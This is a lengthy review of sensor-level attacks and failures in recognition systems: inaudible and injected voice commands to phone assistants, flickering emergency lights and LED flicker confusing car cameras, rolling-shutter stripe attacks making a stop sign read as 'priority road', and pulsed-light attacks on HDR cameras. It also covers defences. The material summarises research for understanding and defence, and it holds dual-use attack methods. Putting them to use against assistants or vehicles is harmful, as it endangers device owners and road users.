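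The framework measures separately how well the wiring picks up a signal and how the converter responds to it. It distinguishes three degrees of control: disturbing the readings, producing one chosen waveform, and producing any waveform the converter can represent. It scores an attempt by comparing the recording with the intended waveform, allowing for noise and rounding.

Giechaskiel and colleagues fed signals by cable into the headphone socket of a Motorola phone. An injected 1 kHz tone scored only 0.56 out of 1 as a pure tone, because the circuit had added harmonics. The phone still responded to "OK Google" in all ten attempts at each of 26 radio frequencies, and carried out the full command at 23 of them. An assistant needs only recognisable words, so an injected signal can be quite distorted and still succeed. Because the signals travelled by cable, the test doesn't show that a distant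 transmitter could do the same.

### Keeping ultrasound out

The most direct remedy is a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues recommended this in 2017 and cited the iPhone 6 Plus as an example. Ning and colleagues instead put a small plastic cover over the microphone, with cavities that absorb sound between 16 and 40 kHz. Devices with the cover still recognised every normal command in the tests.

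The cover blocked all inaudible commands at the greatest distances reported for three earlier attacks, and more than 93% at half a metre. The second figure is more informative because one of the three attacks had worked only 50% of the time at its greatest distance, so many of those attempts would probably have failed even without the cover. The cover doesn't stop radio waves, but it blocked laser light completely in a test that used a light sensor rather than an attack on an assistant.

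Blocking ultrasound at the microphone could prevent false commands, but it could also disable features that rely on ultrasound. Some devices use it to detect gestures or nearby objects, and *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes a defence against voice scams that uses it on ordinary phones, including recent models.

Liu and colleagues designed a defence that also relies on the squared term. The phone constantly plays a faint ultrasonic signal. If an inaudible command arrives, the microphone mixes the two signals, which garbles the recovered words. Without an attack, the faint signal has almost no effect on normal speech. At 50 cm, the defence blocked more than 98% of attempts for each of three attacks. It should work only when the difference between the two ultrasonic frequencies falls within the frequency range of speech, though Liu and colleagues report similar success at every frequency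 they tried.

### Detecting injected speech

Software can also look for traces of the squared term. Since m² is never negative, it can make the recovered waveform lopsided, and it adds frequencies that the original voice didn't have. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on ten recordings of "Hey Siri" and tested it on 14 others, half of them injected. It classified all 14 correctly, but with so few samples the true error rate could be as high as about 20%, and all the voices were synthetic.

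The traces also vary between microphones. Ning and colleagues recorded the same injected command on several devices and calculated three features that an earlier detector uses. One of them, a measure of how lopsided the waveform is, differed by 81% between devices. This variation is why the three recent phones accepted an injected command as real. Calibrating the detector for each device model might reduce the problem, but they didn't test that.

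Even a correct detection may come too late to stop an attack. Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023), in *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, distinguish defences that only detect an attack from those that also disable it. A warning that appears after the phone has carried out the command only detects the attack. Switching off the microphone as soon as the software suspects an attack can stop the phone from carrying out the command, but every false alarm then interrupts the user.

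### Checking who is speaking

Speaker verification compares a recorded voice with the owner's, but in 2017 it protected Siri only partly. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then tried the wake phrase in 89 others, of which 35 (39%) woke it. Siri checked the voice only in the wake phrase, so all 89 could give commands once it was listening. Sugawara and colleagues found that many voice-controlled systems had no such check or implemented it badly, for example by allowing repeated guesses at a spoken PIN.

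Voice cloning has since weakened the protection further. Liu and colleagues needed only a short recording of the owner to generate commands in a similar voice, and they measured their success rates using these commands. Verification can reject a stranger's voice, but it checks only whose voice the recording resembles, so a good enough copy of the owner's voice passes whether it reached the microphone as speech or as ultrasound.

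## Rounding, clipping and exposure

Rounding can also erase the quietest sounds in ordinary speech before they reach a recognition model, even when nobody interferes with the recording. A consonant with a hundredth of the largest amplitude the converter can record moves about 20 steps either side of zero at 12 bits, but only just over one step at 8 bits. At 6 bits it moves a third of a step, so the converter records silence.

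### How many bits speech recognition needs

Basu, K J and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting ASR performance*, tested how much of this rounding automatic speech recognition (ASR) can tolerate. The study covers five Indian languages, but the rounding tests used only Hindi. The researchers rounded 16-bit recordings from two public test sets, FLEURS and Kathbath, to 12, 10, 8 and 6 bits. They gave each version to two open models, Indic Conformer and a Hindi version of OpenAI's Whisper. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

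Both models' error rates remained stable at 12 and 10 bits, rose sharply at 8 and rose substantially again at 6. Basu and colleagues plot the error rates without listing them, so it is easier to see where errors start to rise than by how much. They rounded the audio only at test time, and a model trained on coarse recordings might work with fewer bits.

The study used evenly spaced levels, so its result doesn't show that every 8-bit recording is unsuitable. Standard digital telephone lines also use 8 bits, but they space the levels closely near zero and widely for loud sounds, which preserves more of a quiet consonant.

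Mobile phones add a codec, which compresses speech before sending it. Basu and colleagues simulated four generations of mobile network. The codec of the second generation, GSM, consistently increased errors, while Opus, which stood in for 5G, increased them only marginally. For 3G they used no codec but removed everything above 3.4 kHz and halved the sampling rate, and accuracy stayed close to the original. This 3G test removed much the same high frequencies as GSM and did little harm, so most of GSM's extra errors probably came from the codec's coarse coding, although Basu and colleagues conclude that lost bandwidth matters most.

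Software that tries to restore the missing frequencies can increase speech recognition errors. When Basu and colleagues reduced recordings to 4,000 or 8,000 samples a second and then returned them to 16,000, simple interpolation caused moderate losses in accuracy. VoiceFixer and AudioSR, two neural networks designed to make speech sound natural again, produced more errors than interpolation. The researchers suggest that the networks added artificial high-frequency detail that suited human listeners but interfered with the recognition models.

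### What clipping adds to a sound

If a converter clips a sine wave at half its height on both sides, the original frequency keeps about 61% of its amplitude, and a new tone appears at three times that frequency with about 14% of the original amplitude. Fainter tones appear at five times the frequency, seven times and so on. Only odd multiples appear, because the second half of each cycle is still an upside-down copy of the first, and even multiples don't fit that pattern.

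In a recording with 16,000 samples a second, clipping a 3 kHz tone after the anti-aliasing filter produces harmonics at 9 and 15 kHz, which alias to 7 and 1 kHz. The 1 kHz tone is lower than the original tone, so it doesn't look like a harmonic.

Clipping only the tops breaks the symmetry, so even multiples appear as well, and so does the kind of constant offset that gave the accelerometers false readings. Clipping the tops at half the wave's amplitude lowers its average by about 11% of that amplitude. In a sound recording, the offset is inaudible and easy to subtract, but subtracting it doesn't restore the missing tops or remove the added harmonics.

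### Fitting a scene into a camera's range

A camera has to fit a whole scene between its lowest and highest levels at once. Ignoring noise and the tone adjustments that most cameras apply, an 8-bit camera records each pixel as roughly

g · A · t · L, rounded, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 255.

Here L is the brightness of that part of the scene, A is the area of the lens opening (the aperture), t is the exposure time and g is the amplification, which photographers set as ISO sensitivity.

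Suppose a lamp is 10,000 times as bright as the dark car beside it. If the settings place the lamp at 255, the car comes out at 0.03, which rounds to 0. If they place the car at 50, the lamp would come out at 500,000 and is clipped to 255. No choice of g, A and t preserves detail in both, because these settings multiply every part of the scene by the same amount. Some cameras combine several exposures to capture both, but this causes other errors.

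The three settings also have different side effects. A longer exposure blurs moving objects, and a wider aperture keeps a narrower range of distances in focus. Raising the ISO amplifies the signal the sensor has already collected, including the noise, but adds no light.

### Choosing settings for a model

Most tests of image-recognition models imitate poor photographs by adding blur or noise to good ones. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) changed the camera settings instead. They displayed 2,000 labelled pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly, with the ceiling lights on and off and with different apertures, exposure times and ISO values. The resulting collection, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

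ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly labelled 86.3% of the original test pictures but only 32.2% of the photographs taken of them with automatic exposure. Across 27 manual settings it averaged 50.2%, and it reached 80.1% at the best one. The 80.1% is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best setting after checking the answers. The pictures were flat and still, so motion blur and shallow focus probably explain little of the loss, and exposure and noise are likelier causes.

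Larger models lost less accuracy. DINOv2-g, which has more than 40 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, fell from 94.7% to 84.3% under automatic exposure. Training on digitally altered pictures, a common way to make models more robust, didn't reliably help. Adding two aggressive kinds of alteration to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy on digitally damaged images from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Adding real photographs taken under varied settings to the basic training raised the ImageNet-ES score from 49.6% to 55.8%.

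A follow-up study, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025), describes Lens, a system meant to choose the settings automatically. Lens photographs a scene at several settings, runs the model on each photograph, and keeps the one for which the model gives its top answer the highest probability. The researchers also made a second collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with subjects that reflect light instead of emitting it, under six lighting conditions.

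The table gives the percentage of pictures that each model labelled correctly, with automatic exposure (auto) and with Lens. The average covers all 12 models in the study.

| Model | Original pictures | ImageNet-ES, auto | ImageNet-ES, Lens | Diverse, auto | Diverse, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 78.6 | 17.6 | 43.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2 | 51.8 | 81.2 | 21.8 | 45.9 |
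| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 93.0 | 45.5 | 74.4 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 93.1 | 62.8 | 82.9 |
| Average | 90.7 | 59.8 | 85.6 | 34.2 | 59.8 |

Automatic exposure aims to produce pictures that look good to people, while Lens often chose photographs that looked far too dark or too bright. This mismatch is probably only part of the reason automatic exposure did so badly on ImageNet-ES, where it scored below a randomly chosen setting on average (59.8% against 65.6%), since it scored well above a random setting on the reflective subjects (34.2% against 21.4%). ImageNet-ES used a glowing screen in a dark room, which is difficult for automatic exposure, so its results may exaggerate how poorly automatic exposure serves models elsewhere.

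The benefit of choosing a new setting for each scene also varied. On ImageNet-ES, Lens beat the best single setting by 12 percentage points on average. On the reflective subjects the margin was only 1.5 points, although the researchers needed the correct answers to find the best single setting, and Lens works without them.

Taking several photographs also takes time. Capturing all 27 settings took 2.41 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 67 metres. Using only the 18 quickest settings cut the time to 0.16 seconds, in which the car travels about 4 metres. EfficientNet-B0 did just as well with these 18 settings on the screen pictures, but its accuracy on the reflective subjects fell from 39.6% to 31.4%, probably because short exposures left those subjects too dark.

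Lens also depends on the model being less confident when it's wrong. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident model could lead Lens to select a bad photograph. They tested Lens only on labelling still pictures, so their results don't show how well it would work for finding cars on a road.

### Flashing lights and disappearing cars

A flashing light at night is hard to expose for because it keeps changing the brightness of the scene. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such lights could have contributed to 16 documented crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit parked emergency vehicles.

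The researchers fitted emergency lights to ordinary cars and filmed them with seven driver-assistance cameras. Two of the cameras belonged to cars that can steer and control their own speed, a Tesla Model 3 and a car from an unnamed manufacturer. The other five were consumer products that warn the driver of hazards. The researchers then ran four widely used object detectors, YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, on the recordings. A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a driving system ignores objects that score below a threshold.

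In the Tesla footage, the car's scores were above 0.9 while its emergency lights were off. When the lights flashed, the scores from YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN repeatedly fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD's score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. The scores also fluctuated in recordings from the other six cameras and from a phone.

The flashes determine how fast the scores fluctuate. In one test, all four detectors' scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a separate light sensor pointed at the lamps measured the same rate. Changing the phone's frame rate from 24 to 120 frames a second made no difference, which is evidence against aliasing between the flashes and the frames.

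The severity depended on the lights. Faster R-CNN's score was below 0.4 in about 20% of frames with one red and blue set, but stayed above 0.9 in about 90% of frames with a blue set. Colour alone probably doesn't explain this, because blue, yellow and red lights all caused wide fluctuations in another test. Darkness made the problem worse, with Faster R-CNN's lowest score dropping from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in complete darkness.

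Missing a car for a few frames might not matter if other software keeps track of it. Feldman and colleagues therefore added three object trackers, which link detections from one frame to the next. The scores fluctuated just as much, so the trackers didn't make up for the lost detections. The researchers did not test whether a complete driving system would have braked.

### Lens flare or the camera's conversion

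Feldman and colleagues attribute the fluctuation to flare, light that scatters inside the lens and spreads over other parts of the picture. In the Tesla footage, the flare changed the recorded colours of the car. Clipping the bright areas and rounding away detail in the dark ones would count as sensory dissonance, but flare alone does not, because an ideal sensor behind the same lens would have recorded it too.

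Some of the results suggest that conversion contributed. On average, Faster R-CNN's confidence was highest at 10 metres and lower at 3 metres, where the researchers say the lights saturated much of the image. The effect also grew with longer exposures. A longer exposure multiplies the light from the car, the lamps and the flare equally, so without clipping, rounding or noise it would brighten the picture but leave its relative contrasts unchanged.

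The ISO test complicates this explanation. A higher ISO also brightens the picture, so it should cause more clipping, yet it made the scores steadier. The phone may have offset one setting by changing another, and the description of the tests doesn't rule that out.

Removing flare with software didn't solve the problem either. Feldman and colleagues tried four existing flare-removal methods on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. Faster R-CNN's average confidence was 0.63 on the original frames and between 0.44 and 0.59 on the processed ones. The methods may have failed because clipping had already destroyed the detail under the flare, or because they added artefacts of their own. The researchers didn't measure the effects of flare and conversion separately. One way to separate them would be to film the same scene through the same lens with a sensor that doesn't saturate.

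The researchers' remedy, Caracetamol, relies partly on a copy of the detector retrained on night scenes with artificial flashes. A network first removes traces of the flashes from each frame, and the retrained copy processes the cleaned frame. The original detector processes the unaltered frame, and the system combines the two sets of detections.

Average confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.71 for an older version of YOLO, from 0.63 to 0.81 for Faster R-CNN, and only from 0.49 to 0.56 for SSD. Retraining alone brought Faster R-CNN to 0.80, so cleaning the frames added only 0.01. YOLO needed both steps, since retraining alone reached 0.54 and cleaning alone lowered its score slightly. Most versions ran at 30 to 50 frames a second, fast enough for many driving cameras. All the reported measures concern confidence in detected cars, so they don't show whether the retrained detectors report more cars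 that aren't there.

Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector and warn that their findings may not explain the crashes. All four detectors they tested were general-purpose models trained on everyday photographs. Tesla may have trained its detector on many more scenes with emergency lights.

### What US regulators have found

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 16 collisions between Teslas and emergency or road-maintenance vehicles in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). In most of them, the Tesla issued a collision warning immediately before impact, and in about half it braked automatically. Most of the cars therefore detected an obstacle, but too late. Where video existed, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds before impact. Fluctuating confidence could cause such a delay in detection, but so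 could many other faults.

NHTSA's investigation concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes, including 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. Those 211, which include the crashes at emergency scenes, killed 14 people. For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 cases it was at least 5 seconds. The analysis doesn't mention lens flare or clipping, so it neither supports nor refutes the PaniCar explanation.

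Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen their driver alerts. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), NHTSA began checking four months later whether the fix was adequate, after crashes in cars that already had it.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a separate investigation, deals more directly with cameras. It concerns nine crashes involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either didn't detect that the cameras' view had deteriorated or warned the driver only just before impact. NHTSA also found further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The regulator upgraded the investigation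 in March 2026, and the Associated Press's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reported that it could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

Tesla says a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the problem of glare. If this means using the sensor's raw readings, it could avoid losses in later image processing, but it couldn't recover detail from saturated pixels. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced the update or which cars had it.

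Driverless cars also have trouble at emergency scenes. *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA told developers it had found a "clear pattern" of vehicles entering such scenes and failing to respond properly to flashing lights, cones, smoke and fire. Poor exposure is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because many driverless cars carry lidar as well as cameras, and a car can detect a cone and still respond to it wrongly.

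On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026) reports that emergency lights were flashing and that the driver told police he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on, but Digital Trends notes that the car's data logs could show whether it was.

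## How cameras misread changing light

The emergency lights in the PaniCar tests flashed slowly enough for people to see. Many ordinary LED lamps also switch on and off, but so fast that they look steady. A camera with a short exposure can capture such a lamp while it's off, so the lamp appears dark in the image even though people see it as lit.

Manufacturers set an LED lamp's brightness by switching it rapidly on and off. A lamp that is lit for 10% of each cycle looks much dimmer than one that is always on, and its colour stays the same, whereas lowering the current can shift an LED's colour. According to *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues, 2021), the main restriction on the switching frequency is that it must exceed 90 Hz so that people don't notice the flicker. Above that, engineers can choose any frequency, and they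 typically don't consider cameras.

### Lamps that vanish or seem to flash

Suppose a traffic light runs at 90 Hz and is lit 10% of the time. Each cycle lasts 11.1 milliseconds, and the lamp is on for 1.1 of them. A camera in bright daylight might expose for 0.5 milliseconds. It records some of the lamp's light if the exposure starts while the lamp is on or up to 0.5 milliseconds before it turns on, a window of 1.6 milliseconds in each cycle. If exposures start at random moments, about 15% of them record light from the lamp and the rest show it dark.

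Video frames come at regular intervals, though. At exactly 30 frames a second, the lamp completes three whole cycles between frames, so every exposure falls at the same point in the cycle. The lamp then looks either permanently off, with a probability of about 85%, or permanently on.

At 91 Hz, each exposure falls a thirtieth of a cycle later than the one before. The lamp appears in four or five frames in a row, then disappears for about 25, so it seems to flash once a second. The alias formula gives the same frequencies, 0 and 1 Hz, if the frame rate is used as the sampling rate.

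No two real clocks match exactly, but a near match can still cause errors. A lamp flickering at 90.01 Hz takes 100 seconds to drift through a whole cycle relative to the camera, and it can look off for about 85 of those seconds, which is long enough for a car to approach and cross the junction.

Traffic lights are a particular problem because they signal by colour. Of a car's main sensors, only cameras can read colour, according to *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?*, a guide from TIER IV, which develops self-driving technology. Lidar and radar therefore can't help if the camera shows all the lamps dark. A steady red light that appears to flash can also be misread, because in the United States drivers may go on after stopping at a flashing red light. Wittpahl and colleagues warn that a flickering headlamp may be mistaken for a turn signal.

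Software that stores the last colour it detected can fill the gaps in the 91 Hz example, because some frames in every second show the lamp lit. This doesn't work at 90 Hz if no frame shows the lamp lit.

### Longer exposures and what they cost

Flicker was easier to deal with when most lamps ran directly on mains electricity. On a 60 Hz supply, such a lamp brightens and dims 120 times a second. An exposure of 8.33 milliseconds covers one full cycle, so it collects the same amount of light whenever it starts.

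LED lamps have no common flicker frequency, so camera makers set the exposure to last at least one cycle of the slowest lamp they expect, or about 11.1 milliseconds for a 90 Hz lamp. The exposure averages the light before the camera samples it, so it works as a rough anti-aliasing filter. The averaging is imperfect at other frequencies. The same exposure catches either one or two pulses from a 130 Hz lamp, depending on when it starts, so the lamp never disappears but its recorded brightness can double between frames.

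An 11-millisecond exposure collects 22 times as much light as a 0.5-millisecond one, so in daylight much of the picture may clip. TIER IV says the sensors in its own cameras can hold enough charge to avoid this. The longer exposure still causes more motion blur, because a car crossing the view at 100 km/h moves 31 cm in 11 milliseconds, compared with 1.4 cm in 0.5 milliseconds.

Some automotive sensors divide each pixel into a more sensitive part and a less sensitive part. The less sensitive part fills slowly, so it can stay exposed for a whole lamp cycle without saturating, while the more sensitive part records the dark areas. *Automotive 2.1 μm Full-Depth Deep Trench Isolation CMOS Image Sensor* (2023) describes a divided pixel with a capacitor that stores extra charge. This pixel covers a brightness range of 120 decibels, or a million to one, in a single exposure, which is enough for the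 earlier example of a lamp 10,000 times as bright as the car beside it.

*ISET-LFM* (Jamdar, 2026) describes a fundamental trade-off between flicker and motion blur in split-pixel sensors. Software might reduce both, but developers lack public recordings that show the same scene with and without flicker. To address this, Jamdar presents a simulator that produces matching pairs of driving scenes.

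### What the P2020 standard measures

The engineering association IEEE published a standard for the image quality of car cameras in March 2025, after almost nine years of work under the name P2020. IEEE (2025) describes it as a set of metrics and test methods but gives no maximum level of flicker, so the standard gives carmakers a common way to compare cameras without setting a level they must meet.

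Deegan (2022), in *A review of IEEE P2020 flicker metrics*, explains the three measures of flicker that the working group defined. The Flicker Modulation Index compares the brightest and darkest recordings of a lamp:

100 × (brightest − darkest) / (brightest + darkest).

The Flicker Detection Index is the probability that the lamp stands out from its background by a set amount. The Modulation Mitigation Probability is the probability that the recorded brightness falls within a set margin of the expected value.

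A camera can do well on one measure and badly on another. Against a dark background, the 90 Hz lamp with random 0.5-millisecond exposures has a modulation index of 100, the worst possible, and a detection index of only about 0.15. The 130 Hz lamp with the longer exposure still has a modulation index of 33, but its detection index is 1 because every frame shows the lamp. The detection index is probably more important for reading traffic lights.

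Wittpahl and colleagues tested draft versions of the measures on 24 simulated combinations of lamp and exposure, and found a flaw in the third. Its expected brightness was based on a lamp that is always on. A lamp lit 10% of the time produced less than half that value in an 11-millisecond exposure, so a camera could record it steadily and still fail the measure. The researchers concluded that the definition needed more work.

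### Stripes from a rolling shutter

Most cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of pixels one after another, usually from top to bottom. If a lamp flickers during this process, some rows are exposed while it is on and others while it is off, so stripes appear across everything it lights.

If a camera starts exposing each row 15 microseconds after the last, a lamp flickering at 1 kHz completes one cycle every 1,000/15 ≈ 67 rows. An image with 1,080 rows therefore contains about 16 pairs of light and dark stripes. At 30 frames a second, the lamp completes 33⅓ cycles from one frame to the next, so the stripes shift by a third of their spacing.

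The rows sample the lamp nearly 67,000 times a second, so the camera records its flicker without aliasing within a frame. The error occurs because the camera stores the samples stacked from top to bottom, which makes a change over time look like a pattern on the scene.

The exposure time determines how strong the stripes are. If f(t) is the lamp's brightness, r the delay between rows and T the exposure time, the lamp's contribution to row v is proportional to

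∫ f(t) dt, from t = v·r to t = v·r + T.

If the 1 kHz lamp is on half the time and T is 0.1 milliseconds, some rows get full light and others get none. When T is exactly 1 millisecond, every row collects one whole cycle and the stripes vanish. When T is 4.5 milliseconds, faint stripes return, and the brightest rows get 25% more of the lamp's light than the darkest.

Steady light from other sources weakens the stripes too. In *BurstDeflicker* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the recorded brightness is the flicker-free brightness multiplied by

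1 + (L/M − 1)/(k + 1),

where L is the lamp's brightness at that moment, M is its average brightness and k is the strength of the steady light relative to M. When the lamp is off, L is 0. If the steady light is as strong as the lamp's average, k is 1 and the picture loses half its brightness. If it is nine times as strong, the picture loses only a tenth.

Qu and colleagues photographed 369 scenes under artificial light to train software that removes the bands. They argue that a single photograph often isn't enough, because a dark band can look like a shadow. Several frames taken in quick succession make it easier to tell them apart, since the bands move and the shadows of stationary objects don't. A moving shadow could still be mistaken for a band. The researchers added moving figures to their training images to teach the software not to mistake motion for flicker.

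### Stripes made on purpose

In 2021, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues pointed a rapidly pulsed laser at eight cameras (*They See Me Rollin'*). The laser produced stripes in the images from all seven cameras with a rolling shutter, including a phone and a surveillance camera. The eighth camera had a global shutter, which exposes every row at once, and its images showed no stripes.

The researchers reported that such stripes could hide up to 75% of the objects that software would otherwise detect. They tested two detectors. With the most damaging stripes, SSD missed up to 90% of objects and Faster R-CNN up to 65%. Many narrow stripes did more harm than a few wide ones covering the same area, probably because detectors rely on edges and other fine detail.

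Köhler and colleagues measured these rates by recording the stripes in a dark enclosure and digitally adding them to existing driving and surveillance videos. This let them test about 7 million altered frames, but it left out how a camera responds to laser light in a real scene, for example by changing its exposure. Both detectors are also old, so the 75% is stronger evidence that stripes can interfere with detection than of how often they would do so today.

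In a later study, *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) lit a stop sign with flickering coloured LEDs and recorded it from a moving car. A person saw a lit sign, but the car's camera recorded coloured stripes on it. The stripes resemble stickers, but they exist only in the recording, because the camera turned changes in the light over time into a pattern.

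If the stripes drift across the sign, the car misreads it differently from frame to frame and could recognise this as a fault. The researchers therefore tracked the car and adjusted the light to keep the stripes in place on the sign. A second version also used a sensor clipped to the camera's power wire to detect when each frame started. This let an attacker choose how the car would misread the sign, but the attacker would first need access to the car.

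The researchers drove the car past the sign at about 10 km/h in daytime under partly cloudy skies. Randomly placed stripes had almost no effect. Stripes designed to confuse the sign-reading network but not held in place caused errors in 54.5% of frames on average. Holding them in place raised this to 81.5% when the researchers knew the network's inner workings, and to 73.4% when they could only run it and see its answers. But the network gave the same wrong answer in only about half of all frames.

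The version with access to the camera made the network read the stop sign as a "priority road" sign in 83.2% and 82.4% of frames under the same two conditions. The study's most prominent figures, 94% and 97%, come from the best runs of the two versions.

Speeds of 20 and 30 km/h made no noticeable difference, but the camera's exposure did. In a scale model of the road, the network never gave the chosen wrong answer at an exposure of 4 milliseconds. A stop sign 75 cm tall at a distance of 20 metres fills about 150 rows of the image, which the shutter passes in 4.5 milliseconds. If each row is exposed for 4 milliseconds, rows at the top and bottom of the sign collect much of the same light, so the stripes blur together.

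Guo and colleagues argue that self-driving cars usually need exposures below 2 milliseconds to avoid motion blur. This conflicts with the 11 milliseconds recommended for reading LED traffic lights. A camera that uses the longer exposure to prevent flicker should be much harder to mislead with stripes, although the researchers didn't test an exposure that long.

Strong sunlight overwhelmed the LEDs, and a triangular "yield" sign was harder to disguise than a stop sign. The researchers had trained the sign-reading network themselves and didn't connect it to a driving system. The road tests show that the camera and this network can misread a sign for several seconds, but not that a commercial car would ignore it.

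A global shutter prevents the stripes, but it needs extra memory in the sensor, which makes it more expensive. It doesn't solve ordinary flicker, because a short exposure can still miss the lamp's light in every row at once. Köhler and colleagues add that laser light would still reach a global-shutter sensor and brighten the whole image, which is easier to notice than stripes. In one comparison, a check for sudden changes between frames caught every attempt to blind the camera but only 6.55% of the stripe attacks.

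Cameras could also expose the rows in random order, which would scatter the stripes. A car can also compare images from different cameras, since stripes timed for one usually don't work on another with a different exposure or lens. Guo and colleagues point out that this helps less if the software relies on the main camera and uses the other only as a backup. Digital maps can show which sign to expect, but they may lack temporary signs.

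### Merging several exposures

When a scene's brightness varies too much for one exposure, high-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras often take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession. The software uses the shorter exposures for bright areas and the longer ones for dark areas, and adjusts their brightness so that they match.

This works only if the light stays steady while the camera takes all the exposures. Flickering lamps break that condition even without an attacker. Suppose a camera combines a 0.8-millisecond and a 50-millisecond exposure of the 90 Hz traffic light. The long exposure always catches the lamp but may saturate, leaving a white spot with no colour. The software then relies on the short exposure, which misses the lamp about 83% of the time. *A 750 K Photocharge Linear Full Well* (2018), a paper on sensor design, identifies this as the main weakness of taking exposures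 in succession.

Extra light can even make the final picture darker. The 50-millisecond exposure is 62.5 times as long as the 0.8-millisecond one, so a wall that records as level 25 in the long exposure should record as 0.4 in the short one, which rounds to 0. The software normally uses the long exposure for the wall. If a burst of light saturates that exposure, software that discards saturated pixels can use only the short one, and the wall comes out black.

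### The FLASH study

In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone could deliberately cause such failures with pulsed light. Their method, FLASH, requires a clear line of sight to the camera, but neither access to the device nor precise timing. The pulses only have to add more light to some exposures than to others.

The study covered eight camera platforms. The researchers tested seven of them in a dimly lit room, with the light source 2 metres away. In these tests, they compared FLASH with steady light of the same strength at the camera and with flashes at random frequencies. They counted a frame as extremely darkened if it was at least 80% darker than in the comparison recording.

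| Camera | Median change in brightness, against steady light | Extremely darkened, against steady light | Extremely darkened, against random flashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | +213.9% | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | −42.6% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | +317.6% | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | −41.5% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | +350.9% | 0% | 0% |
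| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | +159.1% | 0% | 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | −4.6% | 0% | 0% |

On the iPhone, half the frames were extremely dark and many others were far too bright. The figure is lower when measured against random flashes, which suggests that those flashes also darkened some frames, so precise timing probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

The Wyze security camera gives the clearest evidence that timing matters. Its median image brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 with steady light and 81.5 with random flashes. Under FLASH it was 9.0, darker than with no added light. The camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp, as it would in the dark, in all ten FLASH trials but in none of the ten trials with steady light or the ten with random flashes.

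The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera wasn't merging exposures, yet 27.0% of its frames were at least 50% darker under FLASH than under steady light. Pulsed light can therefore disturb a camera in other ways, perhaps through its automatic exposure. Domeke and colleagues couldn't inspect the separate exposures or the merging software in the commercial cameras, so they inferred from the final pictures that merging caused the darkening. Extreme darkening was much more common on the iPhone and the Wyze, which supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

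Distance and surrounding light limit the effect. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from about 61 levels at 2 metres to 13 at 8 metres. In simulated daylight, the picture changed by less than about 8% even at the closest distance.

### The parked-car trial

The eighth platform was the comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance system OpenPilot. The researchers mounted it in a parked car and placed the light source 3 metres in front of its camera. OpenPilot displayed a green path when the road was clear and a red blocked path when an object was in the way, but it displayed neither under FLASH.

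In the recordings, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 of the 100 frames compared, and its contrast with the background fell by 90.8% in the worst frame. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter instead, with glare around them, and the pedestrian's measured contrast rose.

In this trial, the comparison recordings had the light switched off, so they can't show whether a steady light of the same strength, 3 metres in front of the camera, would have caused the same glare and missing path. Some frames also contained a dark horizontal band, which might come from the rolling shutter rather than from merged exposures.

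The researchers saw only OpenPilot's display and the recorded video, not its internal detections or plans. The car never moved, so the trial doesn't show whether OpenPilot would have failed to brake. A car with radar or lidar might have detected the obstacle with those sensors.

### Rejecting a bad exposure

Once a camera has merged its exposures, software can't easily separate them. Domeke and colleagues therefore checked each exposure before merging. Their program compares the exposure's brightness with a clean or recent reference, discards the exposure if it differs too much, and builds the picture from the rest.

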